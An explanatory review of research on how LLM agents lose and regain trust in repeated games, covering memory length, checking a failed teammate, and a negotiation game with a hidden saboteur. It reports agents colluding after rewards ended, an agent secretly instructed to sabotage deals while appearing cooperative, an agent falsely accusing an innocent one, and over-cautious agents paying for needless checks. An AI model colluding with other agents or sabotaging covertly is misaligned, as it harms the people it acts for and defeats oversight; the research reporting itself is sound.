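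The researchers also argue that distrust spreads from agents with long memories to the rest of the group. Mistral-7B's groups cooperated less with each long-memory agent added. But Llama 4 Scout's mixed groups cooperated about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for its groups in which every agent saw two rounds.

In another test, the agents chose their moves without reasoning first. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 7% of rounds when it reasoned. This was the largest difference, and the researchers highlight the game in which each model's cooperation changed most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in seven and lower in four. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

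Reasoning usually lowered cooperation when the record was long. But a model that answers without reasoning first may be repeating its earlier moves rather than forgiving its partner.

### Replacing the record with invented cooperation

One test kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both agents had cooperated. The next table compares this test with the ordinary trust game.

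| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

The last two conditions had equally long records, so length alone cannot explain the collapse. The content of the record made the difference.

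A sensible reciprocator would also cooperate more after reading that its partner cooperated in 78 of the last 80 rounds, and less after reading about dozens of defections, so this result does not by itself show a fault. The invented rounds also did more than hide defections. The conditions in the first and last columns both included two real rounds, and adding 78 invented ones raised cooperation in all five models, so a long memory of good behaviour apparently helps sustain cooperation.

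Another control used the traveler's dilemma with invented records that mixed full cooperation with full defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative and 3% when they were mixed. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52% to 29%, while the two Llama models stayed at 100%. These results are again consistent with either overreacting to defections or weighing them reasonably.

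Even if each retaliation was a reasonable response to the record, the agents ended up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B earned an average of 189 points per round when it could see two past rounds and 114 when it could see 80. Steady cooperation would have earned it 200 per round.

In *The Memory Curse*, copies of the same model played each other, so the cooperation rates reflect both how often a model defects first and how it responds to a defection. A clearer test of forgiveness would use a scripted partner that defects only once, like the one GPT-4 faced, and vary only how long the defection stays in the agent's prompt. An agent that weighs evidence should become more willing to cooperate as good rounds accumulate, while an unforgiving one would keep defecting until the defection left its prompt.

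In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a simulated plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. They simulated accidents by reversing 3% of the choices at random. As the number of encounters each agent remembered with each neighbour rose from zero to three, cooperation fell from 90% to 8%.

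The prompt also gave each agent a set of personality scores. When Hishiki and colleagues left these out, memory reduced cooperation only from 96% to 51%, so its effect was much larger when some agents were playing suspicious or disagreeable characters. Agents without memory could still see their neighbours' current choices, which may explain why they cooperated so readily, unlike the agents without memory in *The Memory Curse*.

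### Training a model to look ahead

*The Memory Curse* also tested whether training could prevent the collapse. Mistral-7B was trained on 1,751 pieces of reasoning selected from the public goods game because they focused on the future, such as the value of encouraging others to cooperate. The table shows how often the model cooperated when it could see 80 rounds.

| Game | Before training | After training |
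|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

The improvement carried over to three games that were not in the training material. The researchers take this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. They selected examples for their reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98% of those chosen for looking ahead ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to look ahead, or just to cooperate.

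Only a test against a partner that keeps defecting could show whether the trained model looks ahead or forgives unconditionally, because an agent that looks ahead would stop cooperating with such a partner. The researchers report no such test. They tested the model against copies of itself in the four games, and on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming, where its scores changed little. The training may have replaced permanent withdrawal with unconditional forgiveness, which is the opposite extreme and also a failure.

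Ordinary training may partly explain why longer memory lowers cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, compared seven small models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds together, with either two or 40 past rounds visible. Across six games, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. The last two drops are much smaller than the largest in *The Memory Curse*, but all seven models cooperated less with the longer record at both stages.

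Liu and colleagues also gave models records from earlier public goods games and told them that the current round was the last. A player who cares only about points should then keep the money regardless of the record. Models contributed less when they could see the record than when it was hidden, by 16 points at the second stage and 12 at the third. The effect varied widely between models, but it suggests that some of them respond to past behaviour even when they can no longer influence their partners.

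### What limited memory does to people

*The Memory Curse* compares its results with those of an experiment on people by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. To control what people could remember about a partner, the researchers put 368 students into anonymous groups of eight and paired each student with a random group member in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. The screen showed what the two players had done in their last zero, one, two, three or four rounds together. Students had no other way to tell who their partner was.

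Cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two rounds. This rate was significantly higher than with zero or four rounds, but the paper does not report a significant difference from one or three.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. As the record gets longer, defections in it weigh more heavily, but a record of unbroken cooperation also becomes more reassuring. They fitted this formula for the probability that a typical player cooperates:

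probability = (share of visible rounds in which the partner cooperated)^(0.097 × *L*) × (1 − 0.30^*L*)

Here *L* is the number of visible rounds. If the partner always cooperated, the probability rises from 91% with two rounds visible to 99% with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 80% to 76%.

When every visible round was a mutual defection, the students were also more likely to return to cooperation if they saw one round than if they saw two, three or four. Their reluctance after a longer record may be sensible, because four such rounds are stronger evidence than one that the partner will defect again.

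Both people and models cooperate much more when they can see one or two past rounds, and a record without defections supports further cooperation in both. But *The Memory Curse* overstates the similarity when it describes people as overwhelmed by an excessively long memory, since no student saw more than four rounds. The experiment doesn't show how people would use a written record of 80 rounds, or whether they would do better than the models.

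### Erasing the record partway through

If a long record blocks repair, deleting it might bring cooperation back. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* with two OpenAI and two Google models. After 14 of 20 rounds, they removed the partner's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. In half the runs, the agents had never seen any history, so there was nothing to erase. The table shows the change in average cooperation after round 14, in percentage points.

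| Change to the record | All runs | Runs with a visible history |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| Defections removed | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Last three rounds kept | −4.4 | −7.0 |
| Last seven rounds kept | −7.0 | −9.2 |

Monoli and colleagues found that erasing the record did not restore cooperation. They conclude that it deepened the collapse, but their results don't show this, because cooperation fell about as much when they changed nothing. Among agents that had been able to see the history, it fell most when they left the record alone.

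The partner was also a program that always defected, so there was little cooperation to restore. An agent whose record had been cleared would soon have met another defection, and continuing to defect was the right response. The experiment therefore can't show whether forgetting helps repair cooperation with a partner willing to cooperate.

In some runs, the agents also wrote down reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the record had changed. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in these runs and by 2.7 in the others. Monoli and colleagues suggest that the notes held the agents to their earlier conclusions. The gap was similar when the record had not been altered, so it doesn't show that the notes blocked a recovery. Notes still make it harder to get an agent to forget, since a note that a partner can't be trusted may stay in the prompt after the events that led to it are gone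 from the record.

### Forgetting as a form of forgiveness

If an agent cooperates again after its partner defects, the partner can respond the same way whether the agent has forgiven the defection or forgotten it. An agent that forgets also doesn't have to judge when to forgive, which may be why short records worked well for models that responded badly to long ones.

A short memory helps agents return to cooperation only if at least one of them sometimes cooperates while the last defection is still visible, as Gemma-3-12B did. If both agents defect whenever they can see a defection, a single mistake makes them defect forever, however short their records are, just as it would with two players using grim trigger.

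An agent that forgets earlier defections also treats each new one as the first. If a partner in Axelrod's game defects in every tenth round, and the agent sees only two rounds and overlooks any single defection, the partner averages 3.2 points per round and the agent 2.7. The agent never detects the pattern. An 80-round record would show eight defections, and could also show whether a partner's defections were scattered or clustered.

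An agent with a short memory forgets cooperative rounds as well as defections, which can be an advantage when agents are colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents that had learned to collude while they were rewarded for it. After the rewards stopped, the pairs' continued collusion depended on remembering the rewarded period. Remembering only later, unrewarded collusion did not sustain it. The test used only five histories, but it suggests that cutting an agent's record can end cooperation as well as restore it.

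An agent could instead keep the full record and give old defections less weight, or keep a summary such as "one missed delivery in 80, none in the last 50". *The Memory Curse* proposes selective forgetting and summaries as future work but does not test either.

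## How agents check a teammate who has failed

An agent that has lost trust in a partner can keep working with it but check its work. Checking takes time or money, so an agent that skips a check shows that it trusts the partner to be right. Yujiao Chen used this idea in *Trust Between AI Agents*, published in June 2026, to follow six models as trust formed, broke and partly recovered.

### A game that punishes hesitation

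In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent gets one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. A public record shows which agents have endorsed an answer to each puzzle but hides the answer itself. Agents can still put an answer into a password without seeing it.

Each agent starts with four coins and makes one move per round:

| Move | Cost | What happens |
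|---|---|---|
| Check a puzzle | One coin | The agent sees the puzzle and solves it |
| Volunteer a password | None | If it is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies |
| Pass | None | Nothing |

If nobody volunteers in a round, one randomly chosen agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the rest score zero. Agents A, B and C were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right in some games and wrong in others.

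Suppose D's puzzle is 17 + 26 and D has recorded 44. Agent A can see that D has endorsed an answer, but not which one. If A volunteers a password that includes D's answer, A dies. If A instead pays a coin to check the puzzle, it gets 43. The record then shows two conflicting answers, one endorsed by A and one by D, so the team knows that something is wrong. But unless B or C volunteers in that same round, one of the four agents dies.

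These rules favour trusting a teammate over checking their answer. Suppose A is sure of the other answers and expects nobody else to volunteer. If A checks D's puzzle first, A has three coins left and a three-in-four chance of surviving the round, an average of 2.25 coins. Volunteering without checking is worth more unless D is more than 44% likely to be wrong.

### Trust as checks not made

Some models check often, whoever their teammates are, so the number of checks alone is a poor measure of trust. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. In the other conditions, the agents carried a running summary from one game to the next. If a model checks less when it can remember that its teammates have been reliable, the drop measures its trust.

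The table shows the average number of checks per game by the three copies together, leaving out games in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

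The four larger models cut their checks by about 60 to 85% when teammate D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how often it checked. GPT-5.4-mini showed a smaller drop than the larger models, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether that drop could be due to chance.

Chen considers whether the agents had simply learned that checking uses a lot of resources. If so, they would have checked less whatever D did, but most of the models checked more when D had failed once. After several good games, some agents gave D's record as their reason for not checking, which also fits the idea that they trusted D.

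However, most of the drop came from agents no longer checking the other copies of their own model. Without memory, GPT-5.1 already directed only 7% of its checks at D, so it had few checks on D to cut. The measure therefore reflects trust in the whole team more than trust in D.

### Watching the culprit or rechecking everyone

Nobody told the agents when D was wrong. They had to infer it from conflicting answers in the record or from a volunteer's death, which showed that some part of the password was wrong but not which part.

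After D failed in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 still came to check D less than they did without memory, but more than when D had never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as it did without memory. Sonnet checked as little as it did when D had never failed.

In another condition, D was right in the first three games and wrong in the next two. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet 2.9 instead of 2.2. These increases reversed about a third of Opus's earlier drop and a fifth of Sonnet's, although the averages include the three games in which D was right.

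Chen also recorded whose work the agents checked. The left half of the next table shows the share of checks aimed at D. The right half shows roughly how often the agents checked their innocent teammates, as calculated from the shares and the number of checks.

| Model | Checks aimed at D, no memory | Checks aimed at D, after one failure | Checks of innocent teammates, D always right | Checks of innocent teammates, after one failure |
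|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 48% | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 28% | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 25% | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 25% | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14% | 20% | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 22% | 4.31 | 4.05 |

Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focus their checks on the culprit, D, while the two Claude models recheck the whole team. This describes GPT-5.1 well. Gemini 3.1 Pro did check D far more than before, but it also checked its innocent teammates three times as often as when D was reliable, a larger increase than in either Claude model. After one early failure, Sonnet did not check any teammate more often.

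Gemini aimed 28% of its checks at D, which is also less than the third it would aim there if it checked its three teammates equally often. The 28% counts as a large increase only because agents usually began with the first two puzzles and reached D's later, if at all.

Checking innocent teammates can be sensible, because an agent that has seen a volunteer die may not know whose answer was wrong and can only find out by checking everyone. In other settings, agents have suspected teammates with much less reason. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents tried to vote out saboteurs. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others wary. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents all joined DeepSeek in voting against GPT-5, which was innocent.

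In Chen's game, the models checked D less as it kept giving right answers, but after eleven games most still checked it more than they would a reliable teammate. Trust took longer to recover than to form. The students in Abramov and colleagues' trust game also regained most but not all of their trust.

### Two failures together and two apart

The timing of D's failures also mattered. The table shows the results for the two Claude models, again leaving out the games in which D was wrong.

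| Games in which D was wrong | Opus, checks per game | Opus, aimed at D | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 12% | 2.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 25% | 2.2 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.6 | 59% | 2.2 | 45% |

When teammate D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games one and five, the share was 24%, the same as for a teammate that never failed. Sonnet made almost the same number of checks in both cases, so the timing of the failures mainly changed which teammates it checked.

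An agent that only counted D's right and wrong answers would not behave this way. Suppose it starts with one imagined right answer and one imagined wrong one, and estimates the chance that D will be wrong next as the share of wrong answers so far. After eleven games with two failures, its estimate is 3 in 13, or 23%, whatever order they came in. Its average estimate going into the nine games that D got right is 42% if the failures came in games one and two, and 39% if they came in games one and five, so counting predicts almost no difference between the two cases.

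Giving recent games more weight makes the prediction worse. With a learning rate of 0.2, a failure in game five ends up counting about twice as much as one in game two, so the agent should finish more suspicious when the failures were spread apart.

Chen suggests that the agents' running summaries explain the result. Agents can easily summarize two failures in a row as "D is unreliable", and that judgment stays in the summary. The pattern is less clear when three good games separate the failures. Giving the agents the full record instead of a summary would test this explanation.

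The agents may also not have seen the same evidence. After a failure in game one, they may still have been checking D in game two and so have caught the second error. By game five they may have been checking less, and would then have learned from a volunteer's death that an answer was wrong, but not that it was D's. An agent might also reasonably attribute two failures in a row to a lasting fault and two scattered ones to bad luck, although nine right answers should then have convinced it that the fault was gone.

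Clustering does not fully explain how Opus aimed its checks. It aimed a smaller share of them at D after failures in games four and five than after failures in games one and five. The average for the later failures includes the three good games before them, but early and late failures still differed in games nine to eleven, at the end of the series. In those games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D if both failures had come at the start, and 39% if they had come in games four and five. Three good games at the start seem to have protected D's reputation.

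GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their last checks at D after the late failures than after the early ones. The share was 92% versus 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini. The models may have reacted more strongly to a failure that followed a good record, or the late failures may have had more effect because they were more recent.

### What never trusting costs

The next table covers every game in the series where D failed at least once. An agent "dies of indecision" if it is eliminated when nobody volunteers.

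| Model | Checks per game | Survival | Deaths from indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.9 | 75% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 74% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 44% | 99% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never died from a wrong password. It kept checking until it was randomly eliminated. Even when D was always right, Flash averaged only 0.9 of a possible 4 coins, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3.8. GPT-5.1 scored highest and Flash lowest in every condition.

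For the other models, the best amount of trust depended on whether teammate D was reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.8 with a reliable D, but only 1.9 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet scored 3.1 with a reliable D, and its score fell only to 2.7 when D failed.

These results depend on the game's rules. Every model died mostly from indecision, because waiting was deadly and D was wrong in at most three of eleven games. If waiting had been safe, or D had failed more often, Flash's caution could have helped it. Flash is also a smaller model and may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to trust, so its scores don't prove that distrust caused its deaths.

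The samples were small. Each model played five series with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures, and Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive. D's answers followed a fixed list, so D could not apologise, take more care after an error or react to being checked. The study therefore shows how agents judge a teammate, but not how two agents repair a relationship.

### An error is not a betrayal

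The most important limit is that D gained nothing by giving a wrong answer, unlike a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents in Chen's game had reason to doubt D's competence, but no particular reason to doubt its intentions.

People treat doubts about ability differently from doubts about honesty. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains that even skilled people have off days, so one poor performance is weak evidence of low ability. But people believe that an honest person never cheats, so they take one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character. Later honest acts do little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching.

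In the first experiment, 200 students watched an interview with a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised or denied the accusation. The table shows how willing the students were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two columns come from a separate group of 71 students who rated her before and after the accusation.

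| Alleged cause | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Deliberate | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

An accusation of dishonesty did more damage than one of incompetence. Apologising worked better than denial when she was accused of incompetence, but not when she was accused of dishonesty, because an apology confirmed that she had been dishonest. Neither response restored trust completely. In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official investigation then found her guilty or innocent. If she had denied the accusation and was found guilty, students were much less willing to hire her, whichever kind of failure it was.

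Under Bayes' rule, trust could take much longer to recover after cheating than after an error. Suppose a competent partner makes an error in 10% of rounds and an incompetent one in 50%, while an honest partner cheats in 1% and a dishonest one in 30%. One error multiplies the odds that the partner is incompetent by five, and three right answers are enough to undo that. One act of cheating multiplies the odds that the partner is dishonest by 30, and it takes ten honest rounds to undo that. If agents reason similarly, they would take much longer to trust a partner after a betrayal than they took to trust D.

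Checking may also work less well against a dishonest partner. Checking D's puzzle showed whether D's answer was right, but a dishonest partner can behave well when it expects a check and cheat otherwise. A clean record under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

Language models distinguish competence from integrity in written descriptions. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave scenarios such as rating a manager or lending money to a business owner to five models and a group of people. They varied how competent, kind and honest the person in the scenario seemed. The models kept these qualities more separate than the human participants, who tended to see someone with one good quality as good in general. But an agent in a game has to infer the qualities that these descriptions provided.

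Small models can have difficulty checking a teammate who has failed. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner's moves could fail. The model saw which move the partner chose and whether the payoffs matched it, so it could judge intention and ability separately. In the hardest version, the partner chose to cooperate either 15% or 85% of the time, and its moves succeeded either 15% or 85% of the time.

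The researchers asked the model in every round whether its partner was cooperative and whether it was competent. They scored the answers with F1, which falls with both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for perfect answers. The model scored 0.02 on cooperation and 0.06 on competence, which suggests that it almost never recognised a good partner. When prompted to rate the partner's traits after each round and give its evidence, it scored 0.49 and 0.71. An agent may therefore mistake an error for a betrayal partly because its prompt has no instruction to consider the difference.

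An experiment on people suggests a way to test whether agents respond differently to selfishness and error. In *Is Trust for Sale?*, participants watched a player solve maths puzzles, first to earn money for the player and then for a partner. A player who does well in the first stage and badly in the second can evidently solve the puzzles. If D's record showed the same pattern, its wrong answers would look like selfishness instead of error, and researchers could measure how much longer its teammates kept checking them.

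### When a check is worth its price

How many checks an agent should have made in Chen's game is hard to say because it depends on what the other agents do. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built a benchmark in which the best choice can be calculated. It contains 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a safeguard. The prompt gives all the costs and probabilities.

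In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at it. It succeeds 90% of the time at types it is good at and 30% of the time at the others. The agent can pay for a backup instead of delegating. A software change between the first and second jobs may alter the partner's ability at X. The table shows the agent's choice for the last job, where a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5.

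| First X job | Chance of success on the last job | Expected loss from delegating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 73.5% | 3.18 | Delegate |
| Failed | 51% | 5.88 | Pay for the backup |

One failure at X is a good reason to stop relying on the partner for X, but a failure at Y should make no difference, because ability at Y does not predict ability at X.

The next table gives the main results. The middle column covers 32 scenarios in which an agent could test a partner before starting work, but skipping the test was the better choice. The last column covers 36 pairs of invented histories. In 31 of the pairs, the different evidence called for different choices.

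| Model | All three decisions best | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Best choice in both histories (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 29 |

Sol's result shows that a language model can judge almost perfectly how far to rely on a partner, at least when it knows the probabilities. The other models often paid for tests they didn't need. Of their 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs. Qwen and DeepSeek also scored worse because the scoring program could not read some of their replies.

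The models usually reacted to a failure in the right direction, but some were too cautious. One pair of histories differed only in whether a partner's work had passed or failed a quality check. After a pass, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract, and after a failure, it was to switch to one that rewarded good performance. Gemini and Sonnet paid for too much protection in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a pass and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

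Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was to share the work in a way that cost slightly more but showed how well a particular partner performed, which helped with later decisions. Sol made that move in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Chu and Huang compared seven of these scenarios with versions in which the agent could buy the same kind of information as an audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the informative way of sharing the work. An agent that learns only from formal checks can miss evidence that a partner has improved, as can an investor who stops investing.

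The benchmark has no human comparison group, and Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model. Three decisions are too few to show whether trust returns slowly after a failure. A deployed agent would also rarely know the probabilities given in the prompts.

In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also told the models the exact probability of each possible partner state, given everything observed so far. Among decisions with the same history, this corrected four of Luna's errors and caused three new ones. For Haiku, it corrected six and caused five. Part of the difficulty is therefore deciding how much protection a known risk justifies.

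## What too much and too little forgiveness would cost deployed agents

An agent can't always avoid a partner it no longer trusts. A delivery company that wants to build depots may have to negotiate every project with the same city department, union and residents' group, even if one of them wants every project to fail.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, built a negotiation game called TASMAN based on this situation. The same five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project has five issues to settle, such as noise limits and fees, and each issue has four options. The agents take turns proposing a complete package, which passes if at least four of the five accept it, counting the proposer. If no package passes within 15 rounds, every agent gets a fallback payoff.

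Each agent had private scores for the options, and its best possible package was worth 100 points. The four honest agents had fallbacks of roughly 60 to 70 points. The fifth agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement while appearing cooperative. Every project had at least seven packages that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

After each project, the agents rated their trust in one another from 0 to 1, starting from 0.5. They could carry only these ratings into the next negotiation.

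### Identifying a saboteur without getting a deal

Sarker and colleagues focused on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main version of the game, two of the honest agents had instructions to bargain hard. By the fifth project, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust rating at least 82.5% of the time. Across all 20 projects, the figure ranged from 74% to 98%, depending on the model and how it rated trust.

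Gemini agents that chose their own criteria lowered their trust in the saboteur to about 0.2 by the last project. Grok agents that got no advice on using the ratings raised their trust in everyone, including the saboteur (0.62), though they trusted the honest agents more.

In another condition, agents only counted good and bad acts, and a formula calculated trust:

trust = (good evidence + 1) ÷ (good evidence + bad evidence + 2)

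Each project adds at most one unit of evidence, and older evidence loses 10% of its weight after every project. After five entirely bad projects, a partner's trust rating would be 0.16, and four entirely good ones would bring it back to 0.55. Without the fading, the partner would need six good projects to get above 0.5. The fading did not make saboteurs harder to identify. When Sarker and colleagues recalculated the ratings without it, detection fell slightly, from 91.0% to 89.8%. No saboteur reformed, so the experiment didn't test whether agents would cooperate again with one that did.

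The next table shows how many negotiations ended in a deal when agents chose their own criteria for trust. The advice covered how to use the ratings when proposing and voting.

| | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust ratings | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Ratings only | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
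| Ratings and advice | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Random ratings and advice | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

Ratings alone did not significantly increase the number of deals for either model. Adding advice raised Grok's deal rate by up to 23 percentage points, although its ratings in this condition were less accurate than Gemini's. The researchers also gave Grok agents the advice together with ratings formed in the runs without it. With one hard bargainer, this raised the deal rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the agents had been making poor use of the ratings they already had.

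The voting rule explains many of the failures. A package could survive one rejection, so once the saboteur had voted against it, any honest agent could block it. In the main version, an honest agent blocked at least one mutually acceptable package this way in about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust ratings, and in up to 48% of those between Grok agents. The honest agent that cast the second vote against the package had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was therefore decisive.

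Some of this stubbornness came from the prompt, which instructed hard bargainers to reject packages only slightly better than their fallback and to ignore time pressure. But honest agents were also less likely to accept a worthwhile package from a proposer they distrusted, and when Gemini used a fixed list of criteria, most of these proposers were honest hard bargainers.

Agents also lost points by agreeing too readily. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning reached a deal 99.5% of the time in the main version, but in about two thirds of cases an agent accepted less than its fallback. Its honest agents gained an average of 4.8 points over their fallbacks. Gemini agents without trust ratings gained 8.6, even though they made fewer than half as many deals.

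### What one offer is worth after a rupture

TASMAN's saboteurs could not be brought back to cooperating, but a partner that failed by accident might be. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

With Axelrod's payoffs, moving from mutual defection back to mutual cooperation is worth 2 points per round to each player. Suppose an agent can make one cooperative offer that costs it *L* points and has a probability *q* of restoring cooperation for *n* rounds. On average, the offer pays when:

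*q* × 2*n* > *L*

With ten rounds left, restored cooperation is worth 20 points. Offering to resume it by cooperating alone for one round after mutual defection loses 1 point, so the offer is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of working. An offer that loses 30 points would leave the agent worse off even if it worked.

This assumes that the agent loses *L* even if the offer succeeds, as a trustee does when coaxing. It also assumes that both sides would otherwise keep defecting, that restored cooperation lasts for all *n* rounds, and that a failed offer does no further harm. The agent must also have an estimate of *q*. If it loses *L* only when the offer fails, as with a prepayment that a supplier keeps, the condition becomes *q* × 2*n* > (1 − *q*) × *L*. The table shows how likely success must be with ten rounds left.

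| Points at risk | Lost either way | Lost only if the offer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 30 | Never pays | 60% |

An agent that estimates a 10% chance of success should risk 1 point but not 10, since a small offer can test a partner when full trust would be reckless.

A failed offer should also make the agent less willing to try again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the partner is willing to cooperate, and that a willing partner responds to half of all offers. The first offer has a 25% chance of working, the second 17%, the third 10% and the fourth 5.6%. If each attempt uses up one of the ten rounds, the fourth offer would need a 7.1% chance of working to be worth making, so the agent should stop after three.

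### Purchasing, scheduling and shared code

In a hypothetical example, an agent pays a supplier $10 a day for data. Each day's data is worth $15 to the agent and costs the supplier $5 to provide, so each gains $5 from an honest trade. On day ten, the agent pays but receives no data. The table shows the agent's total after 30 days if the failure was a one-day outage, and if the supplier has stopped delivering for good but still takes payments.

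| Buyer's response | One-day outage | Supplier never delivers again |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying in full | $135 | −$165 |
| Never buy again | $35 | $35 |
| Place up to three $1 test orders, resume if one arrives | $130.50 | $32 |

A buyer that forgives everything gives a dishonest supplier a reason to keep cheating, because the supplier earns $255 over the month instead of the $150 it would earn by delivering every day. A buyer that stops ordering permanently after one outage loses $100 of future trade, and so does the supplier. Test orders cost only a few dollars more than the best response in either case.

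Permanent withdrawal costs the buyer less when it has other suppliers. If it could switch immediately to another supplier and gain $4 a day, it would end the month with $115. Test orders can also fail, because a patient, dishonest supplier could deliver the $1 order and then keep the next $10. The buyer therefore needs to remember earlier failures and increase its orders gradually, even though a long record can discourage cooperation.

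In scheduling, the stakes are usually lower. If an agent always rearranges its user's day when another agent cancels, that agent can cancel whenever something better comes up. If it refuses all further meetings after a calendar error, its user may lose a client. The agent could instead offer one provisional slot that expires unless the other agent confirms it.

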